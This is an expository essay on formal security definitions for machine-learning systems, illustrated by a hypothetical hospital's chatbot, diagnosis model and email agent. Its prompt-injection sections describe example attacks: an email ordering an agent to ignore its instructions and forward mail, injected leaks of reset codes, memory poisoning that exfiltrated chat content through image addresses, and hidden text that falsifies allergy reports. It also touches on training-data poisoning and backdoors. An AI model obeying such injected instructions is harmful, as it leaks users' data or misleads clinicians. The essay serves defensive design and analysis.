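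A rule about the text itself, such as a list of banned words, avoids such disagreements, but a user can easily get round it by asking the model to reply in code. Glukhov and colleagues turned this weakness into an impossibility proof in 2023. If a filter must reject every encoded version of a forbidden text, without information about which codes the user can read, it has to reject everything, because any text could be some code for any other. This requirement is far too strict for practical use, but the proof shows that the meaning of a reply depends on its reader as well as its words. The hospital could permit only questions and answers that it had approved in advance, but a stored list of answers would then work almost as well as a language model.

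A judge with a fixed threshold either accepts or rejects each reply, so "the judge accepts 99% of replies to these questions" is an exact requirement. But it is unclear how the judge's verdicts relate to harm. If the judge was trained on rankings, its data showed which of two replies people preferred, but not whether either was acceptable, so someone had to choose the threshold. The raters may also have disagreed about the paracetamol question, and a single score doesn't show that. The judge is also a trained classifier, so attackers can look for harmful replies that it accepts.

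If "harmless" were defined as whatever the judge accepts, and the hospital used the same judge as its checker, the checker could never be wrong. No attacker would have any advantage against it, even one who got the chatbot to give dangerous advice that the judge accepted. With a written policy, people can point to such a reply and argue that the judge got it wrong. The hospital could therefore define "harmless" by the policy, use the judge to enforce it, and have a panel of doctors apply the policy to a sample of replies to see how often they overrule the judge. That would estimate the judge's error rate on similar replies, but it wouldn't limit the errors an attacker could find.

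## Prompt injection, and security defined for a whole agent

The hospital can say exactly which tools its software may use and who may receive a patient's file, even if it never has an exact rule for harmful advice. These rules matter more when the hospital turns its chatbot into an *agent*, a program that lets a language model use tools such as an inbox, a calendar or a web browser to carry out a user's request.

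In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides instructions for the model in text that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a command for the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

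Many defences try to make the model ignore injected instructions, but adaptive attacks beat most of those Nasr and colleagues tested. A designer can instead assume that the model will obey them, and build the rest of the system so that little damage results. The security definition then has to describe the whole agent, not just the model.

### Why noninterference is too strong

A natural candidate is *noninterference*, the requirement that what an observer sees does not depend on secret inputs. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 for ordinary computer systems. For an agent, the secret input $s$ is the user's data. The attacker writes some of the content that the agent reads, $a$, and sees the messages that the agent sends to the attacker, $A(s,a)$. Noninterference requires

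$$A(s_1,a)=A(s_2,a)\quad\text{for all } s_1,\ s_2 \text{ and } a.$$

An agent that meets this requirement reveals nothing about the user's data to the attacker, whatever the attacker writes. Perfect secrecy similarly requires that a ciphertext reveal nothing about the plaintext, but an agent's messages often have to be useful to the strangers who receive them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows this with an assistant called Meeting Reply. Suppose a doctor lets it send her calendar to anyone who emails to ask for a meeting. The person who asks gets a different reply depending on whether she is free on Tuesday or Thursday. The reply depends on secret data, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended. It could satisfy noninterference only by sending the same reply whatever was in her calendar.

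*Declassification* relaxes the requirement with a release policy, which lists the information that the agent may reveal. If the policy releases the calendar, the equation has to hold only when $s_1$ and $s_2$ contain the same calendar, and Meeting Reply passes. However, someone has to write a policy for each task, so an assistant that also confirms referrals and chases test results needs one for each of those. If a policy is too broad, an injection can obtain everything the policy covers. Dongol also objects that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds.

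### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

*Relative security* takes the policy from the task. Dongol and others first developed it for processors that run instructions before determining whether the program needs them, a shortcut that can leak secrets. Dongol now applies it to agents that follow a fixed plan.

In these agents, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model carries out steps such as summarising an email. A *runtime monitor* allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. An injection succeeds if it makes the agent issue a call that isn't in the plan, or corrupts a value that the plan uses.

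Dongol compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. Let $R(s,a)$ be what the attacker sees from the reference. The agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$A(s_1,a)\neq A(s_2,a)\ \text{for some } a \;\Rightarrow\; R(s_1,a')\neq R(s_2,a')\ \text{for some } a'.$$

In words, if an attacker can use an injection to tell two possible sets of user data apart, the attacker could also have told them apart by sending something to an agent that ignores injections. This resembles the comparison between a real channel and a trusted courier, but nobody has to describe an ideal agent from scratch, because the reference is the real agent modified to ignore injections.

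Suppose an attacker sends Meeting Reply an email that doesn't ask for a meeting but says "send your calendar". The agent obeys, so the attacker can tell Tuesday from Thursday. The reference ignores the same email, but $a'$ may differ from $a$, and a genuine meeting request would have made the reference send the same calendar, so the agent passes. Dongol acknowledges that the agent has still done something the doctor didn't authorise, but the attacker has learned only what an honest request would have revealed.

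In a second example, Reset Code, the assistant can also see a private reset code from another task, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. Suppose the code is 4417 in one run and 9032 in another, with the same calendar in both. The agent fails because its replies differ between the runs, while the reference replies identically in both because no email makes it send the code.

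Dongol proves that if the reference reveals at most the calendar, so does a relatively secure agent. The hospital can therefore work out what a plan discloses without considering injections.

The freedom to choose $a'$ makes the definition weaker than it looks, though. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit code and learn only whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. An attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Yet one message has revealed what might otherwise have taken 9,999 guesses. Dongol gives a similar example and defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, in which $a'$ may depend on $a$ but not on the secrets. The agent fails this stricter test because no single guess separates every pair of codes.

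### Taking tools away before the agent reads

Dongol's main theorem gives a simple way to meet the definition. Consider an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. Its plan does not include fetching web pages, but it has a tool that can. Suppose the email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number in the page's address. If the agent fetches the page, the attacker's server receives the number. The monitor can prevent this by revoking the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol calls this revocation a *fence*.

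The theorem covers a fence that, at the first untrusted read, permanently revokes every tool an injection can call. With such a fence, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. Before the read, the model has received no injected instructions. After it, the monitor denies every injected call, and the attacker can't see denied calls. Everything else the agent does comes from the plan, so the reference does it too.

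This argument needs no hardness assumption and covers injections that nobody has thought of yet. It also establishes the stricter, uniform version. But it has several conditions:

- Each injection produces a single tool call. A longer injected program could overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and the fence wouldn't stop the plan's own call.
- The model obeys on a fixed schedule, which can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The content of an injected call may depend on the secrets.
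- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak on its own.
- The run ends. The theorem extends to endless runs only if the model can't go on obeying injections for ever.

If the plan itself gives up the tool for sending messages, it also has to do so before it reads the email. If it gives the tool up only after reading the email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret first. If it gives the tool up after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send private data left over from an earlier session.

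Meeting Reply can't use this method, because it has to send a message after reading one. It could ask the doctor for approval instead. If she approves one use of the sending tool, an injection can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text, only that text can go out. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn something, because an injected attempt to send a secret succeeds only if the secret equals the approved text, and the message then arrives slightly early.

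Of Dongol's 25 small example agents, ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on details such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Some of the "secure" verdicts cover only the one attack in the example, as with Meeting Reply. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all the results. The proofs take up about 31,600 lines. An AI coding tool helped write them, but this matters little because Isabelle checks every step.

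A checked proof can still describe the wrong system, as the proof for Bluetooth pairing did. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real agent has to satisfy, including that a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content. In a reported attack on ChatGPT, a document or web page caused the model to store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation, and the instruction made it display images whose addresses carried the user's messages to the attacker. Dongol shows that a fence stops this attack if it treats the stored memory as untrusted content, but not if it treats the memory as part of a fresh session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that evaluates attacks that build up across sessions.

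### What relative security leaves out

Dongol's definition concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that hijacks the agent without revealing anything to the attacker, for example by making it cancel all of next week's appointments. The definition also excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes along. They have no plan before they read untrusted content, so there is no reference to compare them with. This is a serious restriction because such agents are very common.

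A monitor that denies every call passes trivially, because the reference runs under the same monitor and is equally useless. Usefulness therefore needs a separate requirement, as correctness does in encryption.

Relative security also does not compose, and even removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose a plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also leaks it by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure because the reference reveals the same secret. If the hospital revokes the sending tool but not the fetching tool, the reference no longer reveals the secret but the injection can still leak it, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

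*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives a definition that can cover some hijacking. Someone must first write a rule for what counts as a violation, such as a call to a forbidden tool, and list the information in untrusted content that the agent may use. An agent meets the definition if replacing harmless content with malicious content that contains the same permitted information changes the probability of a violation by at most $\epsilon$. This property is noninterference with permitted leakage.

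Alpay and Alpay tested the idea in 576 runs on two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and counted only exact strings as violations. Putting markers around untrusted text didn't help: 21 of 48 attacks succeeded with the markers and 18 of 48 without any defence. A combined defence that removed the forbidden strings before they reached the model stopped every attack. This was almost certain in advance, because a model is unlikely to repeat a string it never received.

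### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES are two of the leading designs that enforce limits around the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and builds on it.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
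3. The interpreter stores the fact in a variable, with tags that control how the plan may use it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policies.

Suppose a doctor asks CaMeL to send a patient's file to the clinic named in a referral email. An injection in the email can make the quarantined model extract the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan. A policy can then block the tool call if that address isn't authorised to receive the file.

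FIDES labels all data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how the labels combine. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so without reading untrusted data. It may also send data if every recipient is already entitled to read it.

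Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the tools return, whereas the planner in FIDES may read a variable, for instance to carry out a to-do list. From then on, FIDES treats the planner's decisions as untrusted, so the planner can no longer take consequential actions on its own.

Labels can fail to track information revealed by the plan's choices. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so each passes the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode to prevent this kind of leak.

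*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out a subtler gap in CaMeL, based on a classic example. In one version, a program sets two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, to true. If the account balance is high, it sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. Finally, it sends an email if `rich` is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the instruction that would change `rich`, so `rich` never gets a "secret" tag. When the balance is low, the program never changes `tmp`, so `tmp` has no "secret" tag to pass on to `rich`. Either way, `rich` ends up public and reveals whether the balance is high.

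Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof comparable to the noninterference theorem for FIDES, and that the FIDES theorem covers only one fixed agent loop and deliberately ignores some flows of information. They designed a programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. Programmers can override the integrity labels, but only with an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find.

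### Security and completed tasks

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections in the data. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) instead tested several defences, including CaMeL and PromptArmor, on newly generated cases. PromptArmor checks untrusted content before the agent processes it.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
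|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo | None, with suitable policies | 8% more than a basic planner using GPT-4o, 16% more using o1 |
| Agent from Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking only | 2 of 1,296 | About as many as CaMeL without its policy checks |
| CaMeL | New cases | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | New cases | 7.5% | 90% |

Without any defence, 17.5% of the attacks in the new cases succeeded. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases. The gap between CaMeL and PromptArmor in successful attacks could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap in completed tasks could not. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

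The figures for FIDES look better partly because Costa and colleagues measured them with policy checks switched on, and presumably applied the same checks to the basic planner used for comparison. Kolluri and colleagues report that agents under such policies complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo than undefended agents. They argue that this comparison is unfair to the protected agent, because it counts every task the undefended agent finishes, however many of its actions a careful user would want to approve, but counts the protected agent's tasks only if they need no approval.

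Their agent, built on FIDES, knows the policies and takes them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, the agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

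CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Its planner writes a program before seeing any results, so in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only after it was given a description of every tool's output format. The paper calls adding these descriptions a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences.

PromptArmor appears to offer a much better trade-off, but its results don't guarantee protection against other attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections after seeing which ones succeeded. PIGuard, another filter, had blocked all the standard attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones got through. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up against rewritten attacks. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had let the content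 determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email said. Such a request gives the system little basis for telling an authorised action from an injected one.

### What the hospital gains and gives up

Relative security doesn't need Villa's missing predicate for good answers because, like the chosen-plaintext game, it compares messages as strings, regardless of what they mean. It also lets the hospital replace its model without a new proof, as long as the new model meets the theorem's conditions. With an ordinary filter, the hospital would have to run new tests for every new model.

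In return, the hospital has to label the data and decide which sources to trust, decisions it previously left to the model. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, for example, isn't a trusted source in Dongol's sense, because an attacker can write to it. The hospital also has to trust the planner, and the agent can no longer do tasks that it can't plan in advance.

The definition also barely constrains the agent's answers. Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text telling the model to report that the patient has no allergies. The quarantined model follows the instruction, and the agent shows the doctor "no allergies". The agent has sent nothing to the attacker and used no forbidden tool, so it hasn't broken any of the rules above. It can label the answer as coming from an untrusted letter, but the doctor still has to find out whether the patient has allergies.

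## What a precise specification has to state

Two engineers could test the same model against the requirement "the diagnosis model must resist tampering" and disagree about whether it passes, without either making a mistake, if one tampered with the training data and the other with a patient's record. People who verify systems mathematically ask whether a system satisfies a specification in a given environment. According to *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), finding suitable formal versions of the system, the environment and the specification is one of the biggest challenges in verifying neural networks. When there is an attacker, the specification has to state at least eight items.

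| Item | Incomplete requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "The diagnosis service is private." | Whether this covers the training algorithm, the trained model or the whole service, including its log of who asked what |
| Protected thing | "Nobody can learn a patient's data from the model." | One visit or all of them, and the diagnosis or the mere fact of having been a patient |
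| Attacker's access, knowledge and budget | "Outsiders can't copy the model." | Ten thousand queries or ten million |
| Winning condition and judge | "The chatbot gives no harmful advice." | Whether a doctor, the user or another model decides what is harmful |
| Trivial wins | "Nobody can change a patient's diagnosis." | Whether it counts if someone submits a different patient's genuine record |
| Baseline | "The insurance clerk is right at most 70% of the time." | How often the clerk would be right by always guessing "not a patient" |
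| Probability space | "The error rate is below 1%." | Whether the 1% is a share of patients, of training runs or of repeated queries |
| Usefulness | "The model never gives a wrong diagnosis." | Whether a model that never answers is acceptable |

A specification has to state the probability space, which is easy to overlook. If the service adds fresh noise to every query and misdiagnoses each patient 1% of the time, someone who submits the same record 100 times will get at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the service instead misdiagnoses the same 1% of patients every time, resubmitting a record doesn't change the answer.

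Researchers often don't specify the attacker's resources. Papernot notes that early work on adversarial inputs considered the resources an attack requires, but most recent work doesn't. He thinks this is because so much of it concerns images, which an attacker can alter almost instantly and in any way. But in intrusion detection, the defender may keep changing the features the model uses, and each attack could then require much more.

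### Kinds of specification for neural networks

The choice of object can decide whether anyone can write the specification at all. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), consider a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle in its camera images. Nobody can say exactly which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. But the requirement for the whole car fits on one line, where $G$ means "at all times":

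$$G\,[\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{distance to obstacles} > \Delta].$$

A program can check this rule in a simulator, which has the true position of every obstacle. But the rule doesn't determine how accurate the network has to be. Seshia and his collaborators derived constraints on the network's inputs from such rules, though those constraints only showed where to look for failures.

In lecture slides based on this survey, Seshia groups specifications by whether they concern the whole system, the model as a component, or the learning algorithm. Specifications also differ in how much evidence it takes to show a violation. The table applies both distinctions to the hospital.

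| Requirement | Kind | What would show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The software issues no prescription without a doctor's approval | Rule for the whole system | One prescription |
| This patient's diagnosis stays the same if the blood value moves by less than 0.4 | Local robustness | One altered copy of the record |
| Raising the blood sugar alone never changes "diabetes" to another answer | Monotonicity | Two records |
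| Recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms changes no diagnosis | Semantic invariance | Two versions of one record |
| The model diagnoses diabetes equally often in young and old patients | Demographic parity, a kind of fairness | Statistics on many patients |
| Training is differentially private | Property of the learning algorithm | Statistics on many training runs |

Seshia and colleagues call a requirement a *trace property* if a single run of the system can reveal a violation, and a *hyperproperty* if detecting a violation requires comparing several runs. An auditor can check the first requirement from a log of the hospital's prescriptions. But the log might not contain two records that differ only in blood sugar, so the auditor would have to query the model to check monotonicity.

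To specify monotonicity, the hospital needs only the medical judgement that higher blood sugar never counts against the diagnosis, not a norm or a definition of diabetes. But monotonicity is a partial requirement, because a model that answers "diabetes" for everyone meets it. Demographic parity is equally exact, but the hospital shouldn't want it here, because diabetes is more common in older people. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) also treats stability under small changes as one class of specification among many.

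Local robustness concerns one given input. Seshia and colleagues describe two ways to extend it to all inputs, and both can go wrong for a classifier. One forbids any small change that produces a wrong label for the original input. In the hospital's example with a single blood value, patients at −0.1 and 0.1 have different diagnoses, and an attacker could move either value to 0. The model would have to answer both "healthy" and "diabetes" at 0, so no model can meet the requirement. The other version requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs:

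$$\forall x_1, x_2:\quad \|x_1 - x_2\| < \beta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \approx f(x_2).$$

Seshia and colleagues leave the meaning of "similar" open. If it means "the same diagnosis", only a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis can pass, because a chain of small steps connects any two blood values. The formula works well if the output is instead a risk score that changes gradually. The usual robust error avoids the problem by counting failures instead of forbidding them.

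They prefer to define nearness by what an input represents. Let $s$ describe a scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let a rendering procedure turn it into an image $R(s)$. *Semantic robustness* requires similar outputs for $R(s)$ and $R(s')$ whenever $s$ and $s'$ are similar. For the hospital, $s$ would be the patient's condition and $R$ the examination and laboratory tests. This definition handles a patient who skipped breakfast before a blood test better than any norm does. It doesn't cover someone who edits the record afterwards, because the edited numbers didn't come from $R$. Someone also has to supply $R$ and define which scenes are similar. Seshia and colleagues called the work on this very preliminary.

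### Papernot's three open questions

Papernot asks three questions about what a security counterpart to differential privacy would look like. The first is whether guarantees should cover the training data, the algorithm or both. Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, so it holds for whatever data the hospital collects. This matters for privacy because a guarantee that depends on the data can leak information about it. With PATE, for example, an analyst can often prove a smaller privacy loss by looking at how the teachers voted. But the votes depend on patients' records, so publishing the smaller figure reveals something about those records.

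On the other hand, Papernot points out that robust models are probably harder to train on some datasets than on others. No algorithm can guarantee correct diagnoses from records with random labels. A guarantee of correct answers therefore has to include an assumption about the data, as Rejectron's does. The question also leaves out a third object, the trained model, which robustness certificates describe. The hospital can require privacy of the algorithm, stability of the trained model, and accuracy of the model on a stated population.

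His second question is whether one framework should cover attacks on both training and the finished model. The reason he gives for a single framework is that the two may interact, since a defence against adversarial inputs could make poisoning easier or harder. Backdoors are another reason, because Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. If one of the hospital's guarantees assumes honest training data and another assumes unaltered patient records, neither applies to an attacker who poisons the archive and then adds a trigger to a record.

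Using a single framework adds complexity. The game that Villa and colleagues propose covers both stages, but it needs a rule for trivial wins when the attacker can change the training data, and they don't supply one. A reasonable compromise is one threat model for both stages, separate winning conditions for each kind of damage, and at least one guarantee that still holds when the attacker acts at both stages.

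The third question is whether the framework can be independent of the domain. Papernot thinks that researchers' focus on images led them to norms that make little sense elsewhere, and that studying other domains would produce more fundamental definitions. On a National Academies panel with Papernot, Bo Li suggested that the true solution might be defences for particular tasks or domains. For instance, neighbouring parts of an image normally fit together, and an attacker's changes can break this consistency.

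Li was talking about mechanisms and Papernot about specifications, so both could be right. A definition can have a general form and leave one part for each domain to fill in. For example, it can require that for every record $x$, the model gives the right answer for every altered record $x'$ in a set $A(x)$, which each domain chooses. Differential privacy also leaves a part open, since someone has to decide what counts as one record. The risk is that most of the definition's meaning depends on that choice. A model can meet the definition without being robust if $A(x)$ contains only $x$, so anyone who claims to meet it must also publish $A$.

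### Policies for people and policies for machines

Papernot also describes a trade-off between policies abstract enough for people to understand and policies concrete enough for a machine to check. According to the National Academies record, he said that people won't use a defence they don't understand, and that differentially private training has this problem because its noise and clipping mean nothing to outsiders.

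The hospital can write its policy as the 51% limit on the insurance clerk, which a patient can understand, or as $\varepsilon = 0.04$, which a program can track during training. A theorem shows that one implies the other, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between them.

No such theorem links "the model isn't fooled by tampering" to "the answer stays the same for every change with a norm below 0.4". A model can meet the second policy and violate the first, as the experiments with handwritten digits showed. The trade-off is real here, and the hospital should give people the exact version in plain words, such as "the answer stays the same if no more than this changes". This is less reassuring, but it claims no more than a machine can check.

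### Tests for a proposed definition

If people invent definitions, as Rogaway argues, they also need ways to reject bad ones. The cases so far suggest six tests.

1. *Some useful system meets it.* Dalenius's aim for databases fails this test, and so does the version of global robustness that requires two answers at 0.
2. *A useless system doesn't meet it.* Certified deletion fails on its own, since a blank model satisfies it.
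3. *Attacks that everyone regards as harmful violate it.* The 51% limit on the clerk's average accuracy fails, because the attack that exposes 200 patients stays within it.
4. *Someone can detect or audit a violation.* A definition of deletion based only on the model's parameters fails, because nobody can tell from them whether the hospital deleted anything.
5. *Guarantees for parts give a guarantee for the whole.* Differential privacy passes and relative security fails.
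6. *Small changes of wording don't change the verdict.* The three definitions of secrecy for encryption pass, because they are equivalent. The three definitions of a successful attack on a classifier fail badly.

The first two tests matter most, because a definition that fails either can't separate good systems from bad ones. Failing the fifth or sixth is less serious. Relative security is still useful if the hospital checks each agent as a whole, and a definition that is sensitive to wording is usable if everyone adopts the same wording.

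The fourth test often requires planning. Papernot argues that a precise policy has to come before auditing, because the policy determines what to log. For privacy, he suggests recording queries that exactly or nearly match training records. Many such queries in a short time could indicate a membership inference attack. The log can reveal an attempt, but it can't show that the training algorithm is private.

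### A specification for the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital's dataset has 100,000 rows, one for each patient. The hospital trains the model on its own computers with its own random numbers. Attackers know the whole design and the finished model, which they can query without limit. The diagnosis service may refer a patient to a doctor instead of answering.

| Clause | Requirement | Support |
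|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Adding or removing any one patient changes the probability of any result of training by a factor of at most $e^{0.04}$ | Provable |
| Altered laboratory results | Nobody without the laboratory's signing key can get a diagnosis based on a result that the laboratory didn't issue for that patient and date | Provable if forging signatures is hard |
| Altered weight | No change of up to 2 kg in the weight a patient reports can turn one diagnosis into another | Provable |
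| Poisoning | If an attacker inserts up to 39 training records, the probability of any particular wrong answer for any record is at most 4.8 times what it would have been | Provable |
| Accuracy | The service gives the right answer to at least 95% of the patients with each of the three possible answers, and a referral counts as a failure | Only testable |
| Right answer | The right answer is whatever a panel of three doctors decides after a full examination | Human judgement |

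A simple method meets the privacy clause. The hospital writes 1,000 candidate rules for diagnosis without looking at its patients' records. It counts the mistakes $m$ that each rule makes on the training data, gives the rule a weight of $e^{-0.04m}$, and picks one rule at random with probability proportional to its weight. Adding a patient raises each count by 0 or 1, so it multiplies each rule's weight, and the total weight, by a factor between $e^{-0.04}$ and 1. The probability of picking any rule therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{0.04}$.

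The loss in accuracy is small. A rule that makes at least 350 more mistakes than the best rule has less than a millionth of the best rule's weight. Even if nearly all the rules were that bad, the chance of picking one of them would be below 0.1%. The chosen rule's accuracy on the training data is therefore almost certain to be within 0.35 percentage points of the best rule's.

The poisoning clause follows from the privacy clause. Inserting 39 records changes any probability by a factor of at most $e^{39 \times 0.04} \approx 4.8$. Relabelling an existing record counts as a removal and an addition, so the same limit covers only 19 relabelled records.

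To meet the laboratory clause, the service checks a digital signature on every result. The signature must cover the patient's name and the date, or an attacker could reuse a healthy patient's signed result. The weight clause matters because a patient with anorexia may overstate her weight. If the hospital records weight to the nearest 0.1 kg, the service can run its rule on all 41 weights within 2 kg of the reported one and refer the patient unless all the answers agree. Referrals let the service pass where global robustness failed, because they separate patients with different diagnoses.

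The poisoning and weight clauses also hold in combination. Suppose an attacker inserts 39 records and a patient then misreports her weight by 2 kg. Any diagnosis she gets is the one the chosen rule would have given for her true weight, so the probability of a particular wrong diagnosis is still at most 4.8 times what it would have been with honest training data.

Nobody can prove the accuracy clause, but the hospital can test it on 2,000 new patients from each group. If the hospital requires 96% in each sample, a service whose true rate in a group is 95% will pass that group's test about 2% of the time. A service that refers everyone fails, and so does one that always answers "healthy". The test supports a claim about next year's patients only if they resemble this year's, which is a matter of judgement. The privacy clause doesn't cover the test patients, because they weren't in the training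 data.

The numbers in the table are judgements too. A theorem can connect 0.04 with 51%, but it can't determine whether 51% is low enough for the hospital, or whether an intruder could insert more than 39 records.

The specification can be met only if one of the 1,000 rules is good enough, which the hospital can find out only by testing. If the hospital needs a large neural network, the proofs become much harder to get. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal verification is very expensive even in avionics and cryptography, where people use it mainly when regulations require it. They add that extending it to today's large models will require more research.

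### What a taxonomy adds

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The insurance clerk's attack is membership inference (NISTAML.033), a privacy compromise that requires query access. The hospital can use this label to look up known attacks and defences, but it can't use the label to decide whether its model is broken. The earlier grid of attacks had the same limitation. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because they think that depends on the application. They also "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use AI systems in light of the attacks.

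Some of their categories depend on a specification that someone else has to provide. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its "intended objectives". For the hospital's model, those objectives are in the accuracy clause and the panel's decisions. Without that clause and those decisions, two people could agree on what an attacker did and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

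The taxonomy is more useful for finding gaps. It lists six capabilities: control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code, limits on control of the labels, and query access. Source code includes the random number generator, through which a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor. The hospital's specification assumes that nobody has tampered with the generator. The taxonomy also includes model extraction and energy-latency attacks, which use queries to make a service less available. The specification covers neither, though the hospital may be content to leave out extraction because it already assumes that attackers know the model.

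Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results on defences routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions. They recommend measuring accuracy, robustness and other qualities together and plotting the trade-offs. If one defence is more accurate and another more robust, readers can't tell from the plot alone which is better. With a specification that sets a threshold for each quality, they can at least tell whether each defence is acceptable.

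### Design principles where there is no definition

The hospital still has no exact requirement for its chatbot's advice. Designers of ordinary computer systems have also long worked without complete specifications. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets this requirement, because the designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. No one had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience.

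Papernot applies these and two related principles to machine learning. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means refusing access unless there is a reason to allow it. A model could withhold low-confidence answers. A model that keeps learning from new data could test each update on held-back records and discard any that changes performance too much, so an attacker would have to poison the model gradually. The other is *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A training program could lose access to patients' records once training ends.

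The hospital can apply the same principles to its chatbot by keeping it away from patients' files, passing questions about overdoses to a nurse, and keeping a protected log of conversations. These measures are sensible even without a definition of harmful advice, but the principles can't determine whether the hospital has done enough. Papernot concedes that an attacker can probably adapt to any confidence threshold, and the principle of fail-safe defaults doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

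Some of the principles correspond to items in a specification. *Open design*, the rule that security shouldn't depend on keeping the mechanism secret, becomes the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. *Work factor*, which compares the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources, becomes a limit on those resources. Dongol's fence, which revokes an agent's tools before it reads untrusted text, is a form of *least privilege* with an accompanying theorem.

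The principles also remain useful after the hospital has proved its clauses. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the whole system. For example, a patient can still send in someone else's blood even if nobody can forge the laboratory's signature.
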